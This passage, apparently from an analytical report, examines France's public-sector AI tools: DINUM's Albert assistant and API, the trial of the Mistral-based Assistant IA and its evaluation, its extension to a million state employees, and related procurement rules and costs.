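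Inspectors at the ecology ministry met several of these problems when they used Humata, a commercial RAG tool, for their own report, *Déploiement de l’intelligence artificielle (IA) au sein du pôle ministériel* (Fiorina, Fulda and colleagues, 2026). They loaded 54 interview records into it, had it draft 31 profiles of organisations, and estimated the time saved at 30% to 50%. Mistakes in the interview records made the drafts worse, and the inspectors sometimes had to correct the original transcript. Profiles of single organisations came out better than summaries drawing on some thirty documents. The inspectors most liked a window that highlighted the passage behind each statement, which made checking quicker than in their ministry's own AI portal. They also found that reviewers who knew a subject well were less likely to miss a hallucination. Albert used the same technique for the same kind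 of user, but its software and documents were different, so these findings don't measure how well it worked.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose four things each go right in 95% of cases: the document is up to date, the search finds the right block, the model reports it faithfully and the adviser checks the draft properly. If these chances are independent, all four go right in only about 81% of cases (0.95⁴). Many of the other answers will still be correct, since a careful adviser catches errors and an unchecked draft may happen to be accurate. To find out what to repair, DINUM would have to score the search and the writing separately, because an overall accuracy rate would not show where the errors arise.

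### The France Services trial

In November 2024, Dufour and colleagues reported that several France Services counters were testing Albert as a search tool for advisers answering visitors' questions. DINUM was adjusting the tool's functions in response to the testers' feedback. The inspectors do not say how many counters or advisers took part or how long the trial lasted, and they give no measure of accuracy or satisfaction. The launch release and Attal's speech do not give these figures for this trial either.

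The speech gives a satisfaction rate of 96%, but that is for the France Services counters as a whole. The 2,700 counters open at the time helped with more than ten million procedures a year. The missing accuracy figure matters because the network is so large. If advisers had used Albert for 1% of procedures and passed on a wrong answer in 2% of those cases, 2,000 visitors a year would have left with bad advice. Both rates are invented, and the real ones could be much better or much worse.

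DINUM's annual report for 2024 mentions an "Albert MFS", which is presumably this assistant, since the initials fit Maisons France Services, the counters' usual name. The report's passage on AI highlights three of the year's eight incubator products and gives figures for them. Transcr'IA, for example, had transcribed 5,500 hours of teaching videos, and Compar:IA, a site for comparing language models, was handling up to 1,000 requests a day. Albert MFS is not one of the three. The choice may mean little, since annual reports have limited space, but one would expect an administration to include a good result there if it had one.

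A high accuracy rate would not by itself show that Albert was worth having, because advisers could already look things up on Service-Public.fr. A useful test would compare advisers using Albert with advisers using the site's search box. Both groups would answer the same real questions, and specialists would mark the answers without knowing which tool had been used. They would also need to count the wrong answers that reached visitors, since correcting a faulty draft only takes the adviser a little time.

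It is also unclear what DINUM decided at the end of the trial. Its engineers were still changing the assistant's back end on 17 October 2024, according to etalab-ia. In June 2025 the government answered Olive's parliamentary question about extending the ministries' AI experiments, in *Développement de l'intelligence artificielle dans la fonction publique*. The answer discusses the Albert API at some length but does not mention the France Services assistant. By late September 2026, the menu on the site where DINUM's *Albert API* appears offered public servants three AI tools: the Assistant, AI functions in the state's office software and a transcription service. It included Albert only as infrastructure for developers.

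The assistant for advisers apparently disappeared from DINUM's standard offer between late 2024 and late 2026, at least under its original name. The trial may have failed, or it may have been moderately successful and DINUM dropped the assistant because a general chat assistant could do the same job or because nobody wanted to pay for a national roll-out. Dufour and colleagues had advised their own ministry to keep staff regularly informed about its AI projects, including abandoned ones, and not to treat abandonment as failure. A short public notice of that kind would have settled most of the argument about Albert.

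A second assistant, Albert Conversation, was a chat tool for all public servants, which DINUM built by adapting Open WebUI, an external open-source chat interface. The code was last changed on 8 April 2026, and by 19 May the team had archived the repository, making it read-only, according to the catalogue entry for etalab-ia's *albert-conversation*. DINUM was then testing the Assistant IA with 10,000 licences, as described in DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026). It had little reason to maintain two chat tools for the same people, so the most likely explanation is that the Assistant IA replaced Albert Conversation. In 2024, CMVRH also listed a version of Albert inside the Tchap messaging service.

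| Product | Intended users | Main software | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Services assistant (Albert MFS) | Advisers at local counters | DINUM's own back end | On trial in November 2024 |
| Albert Conversation | Public servants in general | Adapted copy of Open WebUI | Code archived by May 2026 |
| Albert API | Developers in public bodies | OpenGateLLM | In service in September 2026 |

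### The criticisms and the official answers

The January 2026 commentary treated Albert's failure as established. A month later, Fiorina and colleagues, commissioned to examine how their own group of ministries was deploying AI, reviewed the technology's main uses. They cited Albert and the chatbots of France Travail, the public employment service, as examples of assistants that answer common questions, draft replies and help people fill in forms. They think such tools free time for more valuable work, provided that users have suitable training and watch for hallucinations. Their review describes this type of tool rather than testing Albert, so it does not settle whether Albert failed.

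The inspectors warn that administrations may be tempted to use AI to apply rules so complicated that officials struggle to understand them. They consider this very risky, because the system may be wrong and may be unable to show how it reached its answer. The warning applies directly to the France Services assistant, though DINUM's design partly addressed the risk from the start. According to the launch release, sources would be visible and a person would still answer the visitor. How much this helped depends on how often advisers followed the links, which DINUM could have measured from its own records.

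The best-supported objection concerns sovereignty. Attal called Albert French and "100 % souveraine" and said that, thanks to it, France would depend on nobody for this policy. But the agriculture inspectors' list of models includes Llama 2, which is American. Dufour and colleagues call only the infrastructure sovereign, because DINUM controlled the hosting and worked with ANSSI and the data protection authority, the CNIL, to protect the data. This is a narrower claim than the Prime Minister's, and the difference may explain some of the later disappointment. His speech presented Albert as a national rival to ChatGPT. It was respectable work by a nine-person team, which had connected good open-weight models to official documents within a year.

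Other criticism has been about duplication. In his question, Olive asked how the government meant to end work in silos and coordinate its various AI incubators. The government replied that the Albert API gave everyone a common base and reduced development costs by sharing them. It also defended DINUM's preference for small trials with volunteers, saying they let it measure a tool's effects before extending it. Both points are sensible, but the second would be more convincing if DINUM had published the measurements for its best-known trial. In November 2025 the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, reported that AI in the state administration remained compartmentalised and poorly coordinated, with a risk of costly duplicates and of dependence on foreign tools, according to a summary by Fiorina and colleagues.

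A co-founder of Odap, a voluntary association that monitors public algorithms, told members of parliament that administrations release very little information about the algorithms and AI they use, according to the Assemblée nationale. She had previously worked at DINUM. DINUM did publish much of Albert's code, which few administrations do for their software. Outsiders can use the code to see how the assistant worked, but not to find out whether advisers found its answers useful.

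### Albert API and OpenGateLLM

The Albert API, the shared service behind the assistants, outlasted them. If twenty ministries each run models on their own chips, the state pays for the infrastructure twenty times and many of the chips sit idle at night. The OECD, in its catalogue of national AI policies, describes the API as a response to this problem that spares public bodies from running their own AI infrastructure.

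The Albert API is DINUM's own instance of OpenGateLLM, software that DINUM publishes as open source, and it runs on machines that DINUM has arranged. Another public body could download OpenGateLLM and run a separate instance with different models. It would have the same gateway but not DINUM's computing power. The repository record for etalab-ia's *OpenGateLLM* describes it as an interface for running models that an organisation hosts itself, and shows that the project was still active at the end of March 2026.

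Suppose a ministry uses a gateway of this kind for an application that sorts incoming letters. For each letter, the application sends the gateway the text, the name of the model to use and a secret key that identifies the project. The gateway checks the key, confirms that the project has not used up its allowance, passes the text to a machine running that model and returns the result. The ministry's developers do not need to know where the machine is or what else it is doing.

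Projects' use of the models is limited because chips are scarce. DINUM's developer guide lists how many requests and how much text a project may send to each family of models per minute and per day, with separate limits for projects in trial and in regular service. State employees can apply online and receive their credentials within 24 hours.

The gateway follows the format of OpenAI's own API, which much AI software already supports. A developer whose program works with an OpenAI model can therefore connect it to the Albert API mostly by changing the address, the key and the name of the model, and can leave fairly easily in the same way. DINUM can also replace a model behind the gateway without asking every ministry to rewrite its software, although each ministry should still repeat its tests, since a new model may respond differently to the same instructions. The gateway is probably the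 most useful thing DINUM built, because the service began with Llama 2 and has used several generations of models since.

In September 2026, DINUM offered open-weight and proprietary models through the gateway, along with document search for RAG, text extraction from scanned pages and document classification. The service ran on Outscale's machines, and DINUM also planned to use Nubo, the finance ministry's internal cloud. A version with formal security approval for the state's internal data was still being finalised. That seems late for a service that administrations had been using since 2024, and it may have kept some more sensitive projects away.

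DINUM reports more than 70 public projects and more than 100,000 requests a week. The number of projects is substantial for a service that nobody has to use, although a "project" could be anything from a national tool to one developer's experiment. The number of requests is modest, since 10,000 officials who each asked a chatbot two questions per working day would generate as many, and France has millions of public employees. The number of questions may be lower still, because a single question in a RAG application can require one request to create an embedding and another to write the answer. The average is roughly 1,400 requests per project per week, or fewer than 300 per working day. DINUM also reports very positive feedback on ease of use, reliability and performance, but cites no survey.

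These figures show that public bodies use the service, but not whether the software built on it saves time, which each project would have to measure itself. They do rule out the broadest version of the claim that Albert failed. The shared service was running in January 2026 and kept running after the commentary appeared.

### Where the difficulties came from

A weak model can explain the assistant's poor early answers better than it can explain why the assistant ended, because DINUM could replace the model and apparently did. Llama 2 was much weaker than the best commercial models of 2023, and Meta had trained it mainly on English text. An adviser who had tried ChatGPT at home would have noticed the difference.

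The documents are harder to judge. Service-Public.fr is well kept, so the assistant had good material on national rules. Getting good material is harder for another administration that wants an assistant for its own subject. According to Dufour and colleagues, DINUM supplied guides for preparing documents but did not prepare the documents itself. They also found that their own ministry needed to improve its data quality before it could make full use of AI. A tool that works at France Services can therefore disappoint elsewhere, even with the same software.

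There is almost no evidence about the interface. DINUM adopted Open WebUI for Albert Conversation instead of designing a chat screen from scratch, and later abandoned that version too, but neither decision proves that users disliked what they had. An assistant in a separate window also has to compete with the search engine that the adviser already has open.

The known staffing and spending figures are small. Nine engineers built the first version. The eight incubator products of 2024 cost €1.2 million together, an average of €150,000 each, and DINUM committed €8.7 million to AI from 2023 to 2025, according to IGAS, IGF and IGA's *AI and the public administration* (2026). Sums like these can pay for a good prototype. A service for 2,700 counters also needs user support, training, document updates and regular testing for as long as it runs, and prototype budgets tend to omit those costs.

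Fiorina and colleagues noticed that DINUM, which used to develop its products by itself, now asks ministries to contribute to the cost of deploying and maintaining them. They also observed that creating a large language model from scratch looked difficult for the state, and that many public bodies wanted to use Mistral. DINUM had already arranged a test of Mistral's proprietary models with the Ministère de l'économie.

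## How civil ministries came to use Mistral's models too

The finance ministry and DINUM signed the agreement for that test on 13 November 2025, eight weeks before the armed forces ministry announced its own contract. When commentators compared the military and civil sides of the state in January, some civil servants had already been using a Mistral model for about a month.

DINUM's partnership with Mistral is older than the defence agreement. According to Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026), the minister Laurent Marcangeli announced a partnership to "equip 10,000 civil servants" and eventually offer Le Chat to all 5.7 million public servants. Marcangeli left the government in October 2025, so the announcement must date from before then. DINUM kept the target of 10,000 civil servants but gave them a product other than Le Chat.

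### How one ministry's money paid for another's order

The agreement is a *délégation de gestion* (management delegation), by which one state service lets another spend part of its budget. French ministries all belong to a single legal entity, the State, so they do not normally contract with each other as buyer and supplier. The delegation instead leaves the money in the finance ministry's accounts and gives DINUM the right to use it for a defined project.

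According to the text published by the Ministère de l'économie, it works like this:

1. The finance ministry creates a project code and makes the money available.
2. DINUM places orders with suppliers under its own contracts and sends the ministry a copy of each order.
3. DINUM checks what the suppliers deliver, certifies it and records the spending in Chorus, the state's accounting system.
4. The ministry decides what to do with any money left over.

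DINUM could spend up to €129,849.19 of the ministry's money and also paid part of the cost itself. In return, it had to provide a chat assistant by the end of 2025, running the commercial model Mistral Medium 3 or a later version. It was then to add other services gradually, possibly including text extraction, transcription and coding help. On paper, this was a test in which the ministry would record how its staff used the tools, and the two sides wanted the results to guide the state's purchases from mid-2026.

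At least 1,359 people at the finance ministry took part in the first survey of testers, so the ceiling on the ministry's share works out at no more than about €96 per tester. That is cheap for half a year, but the ceiling excludes DINUM's share and the time of everyone who organised the trial, so the whole trial cost more.

The delegation expired on 31 December 2025, seven weeks after the signature, while the trial was to continue until June. The likely reason is the budget year: DINUM had to commit the 2025 money before it lapsed, and could then receive the service over the following months. (Either side could also end the delegation early by giving three months' notice, which was longer than the delegation lasted. The clause probably came from a standard template.)

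It is unclear which contract DINUM used to buy from Mistral. The agreement refers to a partnership that DINUM already had with the company, and allows DINUM to spend the money through any public contract, framework agreement or other arrangement it has. DINUM could have signed directly with Mistral, ordered through a central purchasing body, or paid Outscale for a service that included the model. Outsiders therefore know less about the legal basis of this purchase than about that of the armed forces' framework agreement, whose form and duration are public. They know more about the price, however, because the finance ministry published its share to the cent.

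Pooling tools had an obvious appeal because several ministries had built general-purpose assistants that do much the same things, such as summarising and translating. These included the armed forces' GenIAl and two others, MIrAI and PIAG. According to IGAS, DINUM had counted more than 140 AI products across the ministries, with some ministries running none and one running 74. In February 2026 a circular from the Prime Minister made sharing an existing tool the first option for ministries, ahead of buying or building one.

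### Who supplied which part of the Assistant IA

DINUM developed the application, Mistral supplied the model, and Outscale provided the machines, according to L'Informaticien's *L'État va investir 655 M€ dans l'IA pour la fonction publique*. Deun confirms in *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium* that Outscale runs Mistral Medium on its SecNumCloud service, along with a second Mistral model that produces the embeddings needed for document search.

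DINUM could also have bought Mistral's application, Le Chat. In *A New Era of Sovereign AI* (2025), Dassault Systèmes announced on 26 November 2025 that the business version was available on Outscale, its subsidiary, at about the time DINUM was preparing its own assistant. DINUM probably preferred its own interface partly for integration, since its *L'Assistant* mentions many connections under development with La Suite, the state's set of office tools. As with the Albert API, DINUM could also replace the model behind its own interface, whereas dropping Le Chat would mean moving everyone to a new product.

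In April 2026, Schaer, DINUM's director, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that the state had to be able to replace any component of its systems, so that it did not depend on a single supplier and could cope if one went bankrupt (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). The Assistant IA's interface meets this condition. Its model meets it if another would do the job as well on the same machines, but the trial tested only Mistral's.

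The change from Albert to the Assistant IA was smaller than the new name suggests. DINUM had already run chat tools for civil servants that used other organisations' models. The main differences were that it now paid for a proprietary model, rented dedicated machines for it, and had another directorate evaluate the result.

### The people who took part in the evaluation

Carbon (2026), in *L'État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents*, reports that the trial gave access to 10,000 people in the justice, finance, education, culture and higher education ministries and the Prime Minister's services. Carbon and L'Informaticien say it lasted ten months, but DITP, which evaluated it, dates it from December 2025 to June 2026, which is seven months at most. The longer figure may include preparation or an earlier pilot.

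DITP worked on the evaluation with DINUM, the finance and justice ministries and social scientists from three research groups. Carbon calls the evaluation independent. DITP and DINUM are separate directorates, but both answer to the minister who was promoting the assistant, so "internal, with outside researchers" would be more accurate. The evaluation was still serious, and DITP published several results that were unfavourable to the assistant.

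Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires.

| Date | Ministry | Purpose | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Finance | Profile of the testers | 1,359 |
| January 2026 | Justice | Users' opinions | 700 |
| March 2026 | Finance | Users' opinions | 874 |
| May 2026 | Finance | People who had not tried the assistant | 221 |
| June 2026 | Finance | End of the trial | 465 |

Justice ministry staff also received a questionnaire on their profile at the start. DITP added 19 interviews and three focus groups with 33 participants in all. Testers in the other four parts of the state were not surveyed.

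DITP warns that its sample does not reflect the civil service as a whole. Category A, the highest of the three grades in the French civil service, accounted for 86% of respondents, and category C, which includes most clerical staff, for only 3%. More than a third of respondents managed other people, and only 20% were beginners with generative AI.

The survey mostly missed clerical staff, who may have the most to gain or lose. IGAS estimates that 13% to 20% of French public sector jobs are significantly exposed to AI, particularly in administrative and support work. A senior official who drafts policy notes might find a summary useful and spot its mistakes, but someone who processes files all day might get little from a chat window and may need a tool connected to the filing system.

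### What testers did with the assistant

DITP classified 71% of respondents' uses of the assistant as producing something, such as a draft, summary, correction or translation, and 28% as requests for information or advice. At the finance ministry, half of respondents used it at least once a week, and another 41% at least once a month.

The number of people replying there fell by about two-thirds, from 1,359 in December to 465 in June. If people who had stopped using the assistant were less likely to answer a survey about it, the June results are too favourable. Suppose the 465 all belonged to the original 1,359 and half of them used the assistant weekly. The true share of weekly users among the 1,359 would then lie between 17%, if none of the 894 who dropped out used it weekly, and 83%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the real figure was probably below 50%.

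DINUM's server data provide a check that does not depend on who answers surveys. They show more than half a million messages and 150,000 uploaded documents from 10,000 users in the first six months. That is about 50 messages per person, or two a week, and 15 documents. Since one conversation often takes several messages, the average user probably opened the assistant a few times a month. But the average may combine a large group of regular users with another that gave up after the first week. DINUM could show whether it does by publishing the number of people active each week, which any service with a login can calculate.

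Among the testers at the two ministries, 75% considered the assistant useful for their job and 65% would recommend it to a colleague. Although 56% said it led them to use foreign tools such as ChatGPT less often for work, 57% thought other generative AI tools met their needs better.

Carbon, writing for Contrepoints, a French news site with free-market views, accuses the government of promoting the first three figures in its press kit and leaving out the fourth. That criticism of the press kit is fair, but the 57% does not mean that most testers disliked the assistant, since many of the same people must also have found it useful. They were comparing it with products that most of them already knew, from companies that spend far more on their models. One tester said the assistant's answers were sometimes rather short, while ChatGPT's were more complete and better structured. DINUM could fix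 some of that by rewriting the assistant's hidden instructions, without changing the model.

### Time saved

Sixty-six percent of respondents said the assistant saved them time. Of these, 4% estimated the saving at several hours a day, and the rest were split almost evenly between several hours a week and less than an hour a week. The questionnaire had no option between those two, so someone who saved an hour and a half a week had to choose an answer that was too high or too low.

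People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, because they have to imagine how long the task would have taken without it. They also tend to count the minutes spent writing and forget those spent rewording a request or checking the answer. A tool that saves one person time can also create work for another. A manager told DITP that the assistant generally saved no time, because everything still had to be validated. DITP calls this a "supervision debt", one of 13 delayed or hidden costs that it thinks administrations should expect.

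The focus groups produced better evidence, because DITP timed the participants. Each person wrote an email and summarised a six-page document. Some wrote the email alone and then used the assistant for the summary, while the others used it only for the email. Two independent markers then scored the texts out of 20.

| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Average saving | Score without AI | Score with AI |
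|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 21 min | 19 min | 2.5 min | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summary | 33 min | 28 min | 5.4 min | 14.15 | 15.43 |

All four differences favour the assistant and, reassuringly, the texts did not get worse as people worked faster. But there were only 33 participants, and different people did each task with and without help, so each average rests on about 16 people. A few naturally fast writers in one group could produce a gap like this. If individual times typically varied by eight minutes around the average (an invented figure), chance alone would often produce a difference of about 2.8 minutes between the groups. The time saved on emails could then easily be due to chance, and the time saved on summaries would be suggestive but not conclusive.

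The participants were also volunteers doing set exercises, and DITP writes that these results can "in no case" be generalised to all public servants. Yet L'Informaticien reported that the government announced time savings of up to 16% on document summaries in the tests. The figure almost certainly comes from this exercise, because 5.4 minutes is 16% of 33 minutes. The saving on emails was 12%, and nobody measured savings on any other task.

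A real saving of five minutes per summary would be worth something across a large administration, provided that officials write many summaries and use the time well. DINUM could have run a stronger test cheaply by giving licences to randomly chosen offices first and to the others three months later, then comparing how long both groups took to deal with ordinary files. With 10,000 licences, the trial was easily large enough for this.

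### Errors and reasons for not using the assistant

The evaluation shows how much people worried about the assistant's mistakes, but not how often it made them. In the June questionnaire at the finance ministry, 76% of respondents cited possible errors as a risk, 60% leaks of sensitive or confidential data, 53% the environmental impact, 46% the loss of knowledge or skills, and 25% job cuts. The markers' scores in the focus groups are only a partial substitute for an error rate, because a summary with an invented date can still score 15 out of 20.

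DITP also asked what held people back. Of 1,139 respondents, fewer than 200 gave the most common reason, a lack of trust in the reliability of the answers. The next most common was not knowing which functions suited their job. Many also said they needed training. Others mentioned lack of habit, unsatisfactory answers, technical trouble or not being able to enter sensitive data, while 155 saw no particular obstacle.

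The fear of leaks is awkward, because the hosting was supposed to be the assistant's major advantage over ChatGPT. It suggests that many testers did not know what the SecNumCloud qualification covered or did not trust it. Even on a SecNumCloud service, however, a ministry may forbid its staff to enter some kinds of data, such as classified information or personal files.

Training might help with several of these problems. During the trial, 60.5% of testers felt that their skills had improved, and 80% tried at least two kinds of use. But 43% of the beginners stuck to one, which DITP thinks may limit their ability to compare and check results. This could be a bigger problem in a wider launch, where beginners will probably make up much more than a fifth of users.

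### The extension to a million state employees

The government extended the assistant to about a million state employees on 16 June 2026, according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026). DITP's final questionnaire took place the same month, but the government had already decided on the extension. On 20 May, David Amiel, the minister for public action and accounts, told the parliamentary inquiry that general release was planned for that year, as recorded in Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026). The ministère de la Justice had announced the deployment of its own tool, Mon Assistant Justice, on 12 May, and later described it as a version of the interministerial assistant.

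The trial could still have influenced how the government extended the assistant, but it had little effect on the decision to extend it. Amiel's reason for the extension was urgency. He told the inquiry that officials were already using consumer tools without permission because those tools worked, and that the state would lose the battle if it had no good alternative. He also said his fear was offering tools that nobody would use.

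In an April survey of public servants by DITP (2026), 55% of respondents said they used chatbots at work on their own initiative, although 85% also used AI tools supplied by their employer. These respondents were probably keener on AI than average, since 89% used it at work. IGAS cites a lower figure of 40% for local authority staff who use AI without permission. Either figure would mean that a great deal of public information is passing through services the state does not control. The inspectorates also made a secure general assistant for all public servants the first of their 13 proposals, so the government had support for moving quickly.

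But many of the million people who get accounts will never use the assistant. IGAS estimates that half of public servants, such as teachers during lessons and police officers on patrol, are barely exposed to AI in their work.

### The €655 million plan and the ban on ChatGPT

The extension was part of the "Notre IA" (our AI) plan, which Clubic's *L'État dévoile comment il compte utiliser l'IA pour simplifier tous vos courriers* (2026) describes as an attempt to modernise public services with sovereign tools and reduce dependence on big technology companies. The Prime Minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced an additional €655 million for it. According to IGAS, DINUM, the ministries and the employment service France Travail had together committed €53.6 million to AI from 2023 to 2025, about a twelfth of the new amount.

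The €655 million covers more than the assistant. State employees also received Transcripts, which turns recordings into text; DiploIA, a translator for 64 languages that the foreign ministry had developed; and automatic meeting minutes in Visio, the state's videoconferencing service. According to National Technology News' *French government announces €655m AI investment for public services*, the national health insurance system will also run AI services for citizens, and a new platform will make public data easier for researchers, businesses and local authorities to use. Because the money covers all of this, dividing it by a million employees would not give a meaningful price per user.

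Some of the money may not be new, either. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, Valentin, a member of parliament, describes it as coming through France 2030, an investment programme that the government launched in 2021 with €54 billion. "Additional" may mean additional for AI but taken from other parts of the programme.

Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, reports that to protect sensitive data, the state banned its staff from using AI such as ChatGPT and required them to use a French model. DINUM (2026) justifies this in its guide for state employees on the grounds that the data belong to French citizens and should not pass through servers the state does not control. It also reminds officials that they remain responsible for the decisions they sign.

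Officials had been free to compare the assistant with ChatGPT during the trial, and most preferred other tools. A ministry can block ChatGPT on its network but not on an employee's phone, and employees who are convinced that ChatGPT is better have a reason to get round the block. Amiel seemed aware of this in May, when he said the state could ban Teams and Zoom in 2027 because Visio had become good enough to replace them. The testers did not yet think the assistant was good enough to replace its competitors when the ban on them came. The best argument for the ban is that the 56% who used foreign tools less had done so voluntarily, so a clear rule might persuade many of the others.

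### Bills that rise with use

By the autumn the government was worried about officials using AI too much. La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (12 October 2026) reported that the government was considering restricting their use of AI and had asked DINUM for an urgent policy, because paying by the token was increasing the bills.

A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies often charge for every token a model reads or writes. The cost of a conversation therefore depends more on the amount of text than on the number of questions. Suppose an official uploads a 20,000-token report and asks five questions about it. In a simple application, the model has to read the whole report for each question, so it reads at least 100,000 tokens, and it might write 2,500. A short question without a document might require the model to read only 500 tokens and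 write 500.

The table assumes that a million officials work 45 weeks a year, and that the supplier charges €1 per million tokens read and €3 per million written. **The prices and habits are invented.**

| What each official does | Cost per conversation | Cost per year for a million officials |
|---|---|---|
| One short question a week | €0.002 | €90,000 |
| Five questions about a long report, once a week | €0.11 | €4.8 million |
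| The same, every working day | €0.11 | €24 million |

The bill in the last row is almost 270 times the bill in the first, though the number of users and the price list are the same. Software can reduce the difference by storing the report in processed form between questions. But AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, push costs up again because the model may have to read everything so far at each step. A ministry could badly underestimate its bill if it budgets from a trial in which people, not yet used to the tool, sent two messages a week.

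It is unclear how much of the October problem came from the Assistant IA. The trial ran on dedicated machines, and a buyer who rents machines usually pays for their capacity, not for the number of tokens they process. Heavy use then causes queues instead of a larger bill, until the buyer rents more machines. The bills may have come mainly from other tools, such as coding assistants that individual ministries had bought. Universities testing Mistral's models under Amue's separate scheme avoided the problem with a daily allowance of 150,000 tokens for each share a university buys. The conversation about the long report would use more than two-thirds of one share's daily allowance.

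A fixed price per user would make the budget predictable, but the state would also pay for people who never log in. At €200 a licence, the invented price used earlier for the armed forces, a million accounts would cost €200 million a year. Paying by use is probably cheaper if many employees have little use for the assistant. But the most successful tools then cost the most, and a finance minister sees that cost long before anyone can measure the benefit.

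Usage limits could also undermine the June policy. An official who reaches the limit halfway through a report may well finish it with a free consumer chatbot. Limiting only the most expensive uses, or providing a cheaper model for simple questions, would carry less risk than a flat quota. IGAS had warned in April that the costs of AI were hard to estimate and often exceeded forecasts.

Amiel also looked for savings in ministries' contracts with IT service companies. In September he asked ministries to reopen them, according to Loupia (2026), in *Avec l'IA, Bercy veut faire payer moins cher les prestations informatiques*. He argued that generative AI let these companies do more work in less time, so the state should share in the gain. The state spends €4.2 billion a year on digital technology, so if the ministries succeed, the savings could pay for a lot of tokens.

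### The missing long-term contract

The November agreement was meant to inform purchases from mid-2026, but no lasting contract for the assistant appears to have been announced by early December. One may still exist, since DINUM could have extended its existing arrangement with Mistral and Outscale, or ordered through a central purchasing body, without much publicity. DINUM must have some legal basis for a service open to a million people, and L'Informaticien named the same two companies as partners when the extension began.

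The universities show how the process could be more open. From the outset, Amue presented its trial as preparation for a framework agreement, which would be awarded after a European call for tenders because of the amounts involved. It had not decided whether to choose one supplier or several. Mistral would have an advantage because staff already knew its product, but other companies could compete.

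Amiel has described a different plan for the ministries. He told the inquiry in May that the state should form large partnerships so that it could apply one policy everywhere and negotiate better prices and service. Ariane, a new authority for the state's digital technology and AI, would be responsible for this. It would grow out of DINUM and was still being set up. In September he also signed a pact with French software industry bodies, described in DINUM's *Pacte Numérique et IA*, to speed up the use of sovereign tools. The pact commits the government to a dialogue with the industry but does not require it to buy from any particular company.

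Each month of general use strengthens Mistral's position. Officials save prompts that work with its model, ministries write training material around it, and developers connect it to other software. Changing supplier remains possible but becomes more expensive. DINUM would negotiate from its strongest position if it tested a second model behind the same interface before signing a long-term contract.

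## The rules and budgets that decide whether a ministry builds or buys

A long-term contract for the assistant would fall under rules that the government rewrote in 2026. The Prime Minister signed a circular on digital purchasing on 5 February. DINUM's powers over large projects had also changed by April, and on 26 November the government issued the decree that turns DINUM into Ariane.

A circular is an instruction to the state's own services and carries less weight than a law. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence, doubted that a circular would be enough. He pointed out that an earlier one had told ministries to use trusted cloud services, and that some projects moved only after parliament wrote the principle into law. Schaer answered that most ministries were already applying the cloud circular, and that the law mainly made it more visible and extended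 it to more public bodies. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026) records their exchange of 14 April 2026 and gives the fullest account of how DINUM understood its own role.

### Existing tools first, custom development last

Under the February circular, a ministry with a new need must first look for an existing product. Schaer included in this category both digital commons (open-source software that a community of users maintains and improves) and off-the-shelf services from companies. The ministry should commission custom development only if neither meets the need.

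Numeum, a trade association for French digital companies, described a stricter sequence in *Digital public procurement* (2026). On its reading, ministries *may* use shared tools the administration has already developed, but if none is available or suitable, they *must* give priority to the private sector before building anything. The difference affects a ministry choosing between the Assistant IA and Le Chat. Both already exist, so the ban on unnecessary development does not settle the choice, and the ministry has to compare them.

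It compares them on three criteria: business performance (how well the product does the job), digital sovereignty and security. Sovereignty comes second, after performance, according to Delsol Avocats' *The Lecornu Circular Of 5 February 2026 Reaffirms The Requirement For SecNumCloud* (2026). The law firm's summary divides it into three parts:

- protection from non-European laws that reach beyond their own territory;
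- the ability to replace a component;
- French or European control of key technologies.

This definition is more useful than the word "sovereign" alone because a product can meet one part and fail another. Albert running Meta's Llama did well on the first two parts but not on the third. A proprietary Mistral model on Outscale's machines does well on the first and third, but may fail the second if switching to another model would mean a ministry had to redo a lot of work.

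Suppose a ministry wants software that sorts incoming letters by subject. It first checks whether it can reuse another ministry's tool, or whether its own developers can connect a simple one to the Albert API. If not, it looks for a commercial product. If the letters contain health data or other particularly sensitive information, the product must be hosted on a SecNumCloud service or one of the state's two internal clouds, Pi and Nubo, which ANSSI has assessed as equivalent. That may rule out the most accurate product. For less sensitive letters, the ministry is freer to put performance first. It can't exclude bidders just because they are American, however. Schaer told the inquiry that the French procurement code contains no rule of European preference, so a buyer has to express its concerns as requirements, for example on hosting or on how easily it can leave the supplier.

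Many purchases combine buying and building. Chorus, the state's accounting system, runs on software from the German company SAP, and ministries often adapt commercial packages to their own procedures. Schaer warned that too much adaptation could become very expensive and complicate security and maintenance. A ministry that rewrites a third of a package still pays the supplier's licence fees and also takes on most of the problems of custom software.

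The ranking also depends on custom development being expensive, and AI may be changing that. Archimag's *Bercy demande aux ministères de réduire les factures des prestataires numériques* (2026) describes how Amiel cited suppliers' productivity gains from AI when asking ministries in September to cut their contractors' bills. If code is getting cheaper to write, off-the-shelf products lose some of their cost advantage. But the ministry would still have to maintain, secure and document whatever its contractors wrote, often for a decade or more.

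### How a ministry finds out what exists

The principle of "existing solutions first" does little to help buyers who don't know what exists. In 2025 DINUM launched a call for expressions of interest to identify AI products that could meet public bodies' needs. It was probably the same call that was meant to find technologies for the Albert API and was open to any legal entity in the European Union.

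DINUM published the results as a table on its website. One column shows whether the product can run on a SecNumCloud service, which very few could when the call opened. Most AI companies sell their products as online services because customers rarely have enough computing power of their own, so a ministry needs to know whose machines its data will be on. Schaer added that a supplier might start on ordinary hosting and move to a qualified service later.

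To buy a product listed in the table, a ministry still has to run its own procedure, use an existing framework agreement or order through a central purchasing body such as Ugap. It should also test the product, because a listing does not guarantee that the product is accurate. For a small company, being listed mainly means that buyers can find it.

The state risks having too many lists. DINUM was also preparing a catalogue of digital commons for the summer of 2026, and the software industry's joint committee with the state was preparing a catalogue of sovereign French products. The three inspectorates want each administration to keep a map of its AI projects. In *Souveraineté numérique*, the state's advisory council on AI and digital affairs (CIANUM) proposes a national map of existing software components and a public label for off-the-shelf products. The label would probably help buyers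 most, if someone tested the products before awarding it.

### DINUM's binding opinion and the new thresholds

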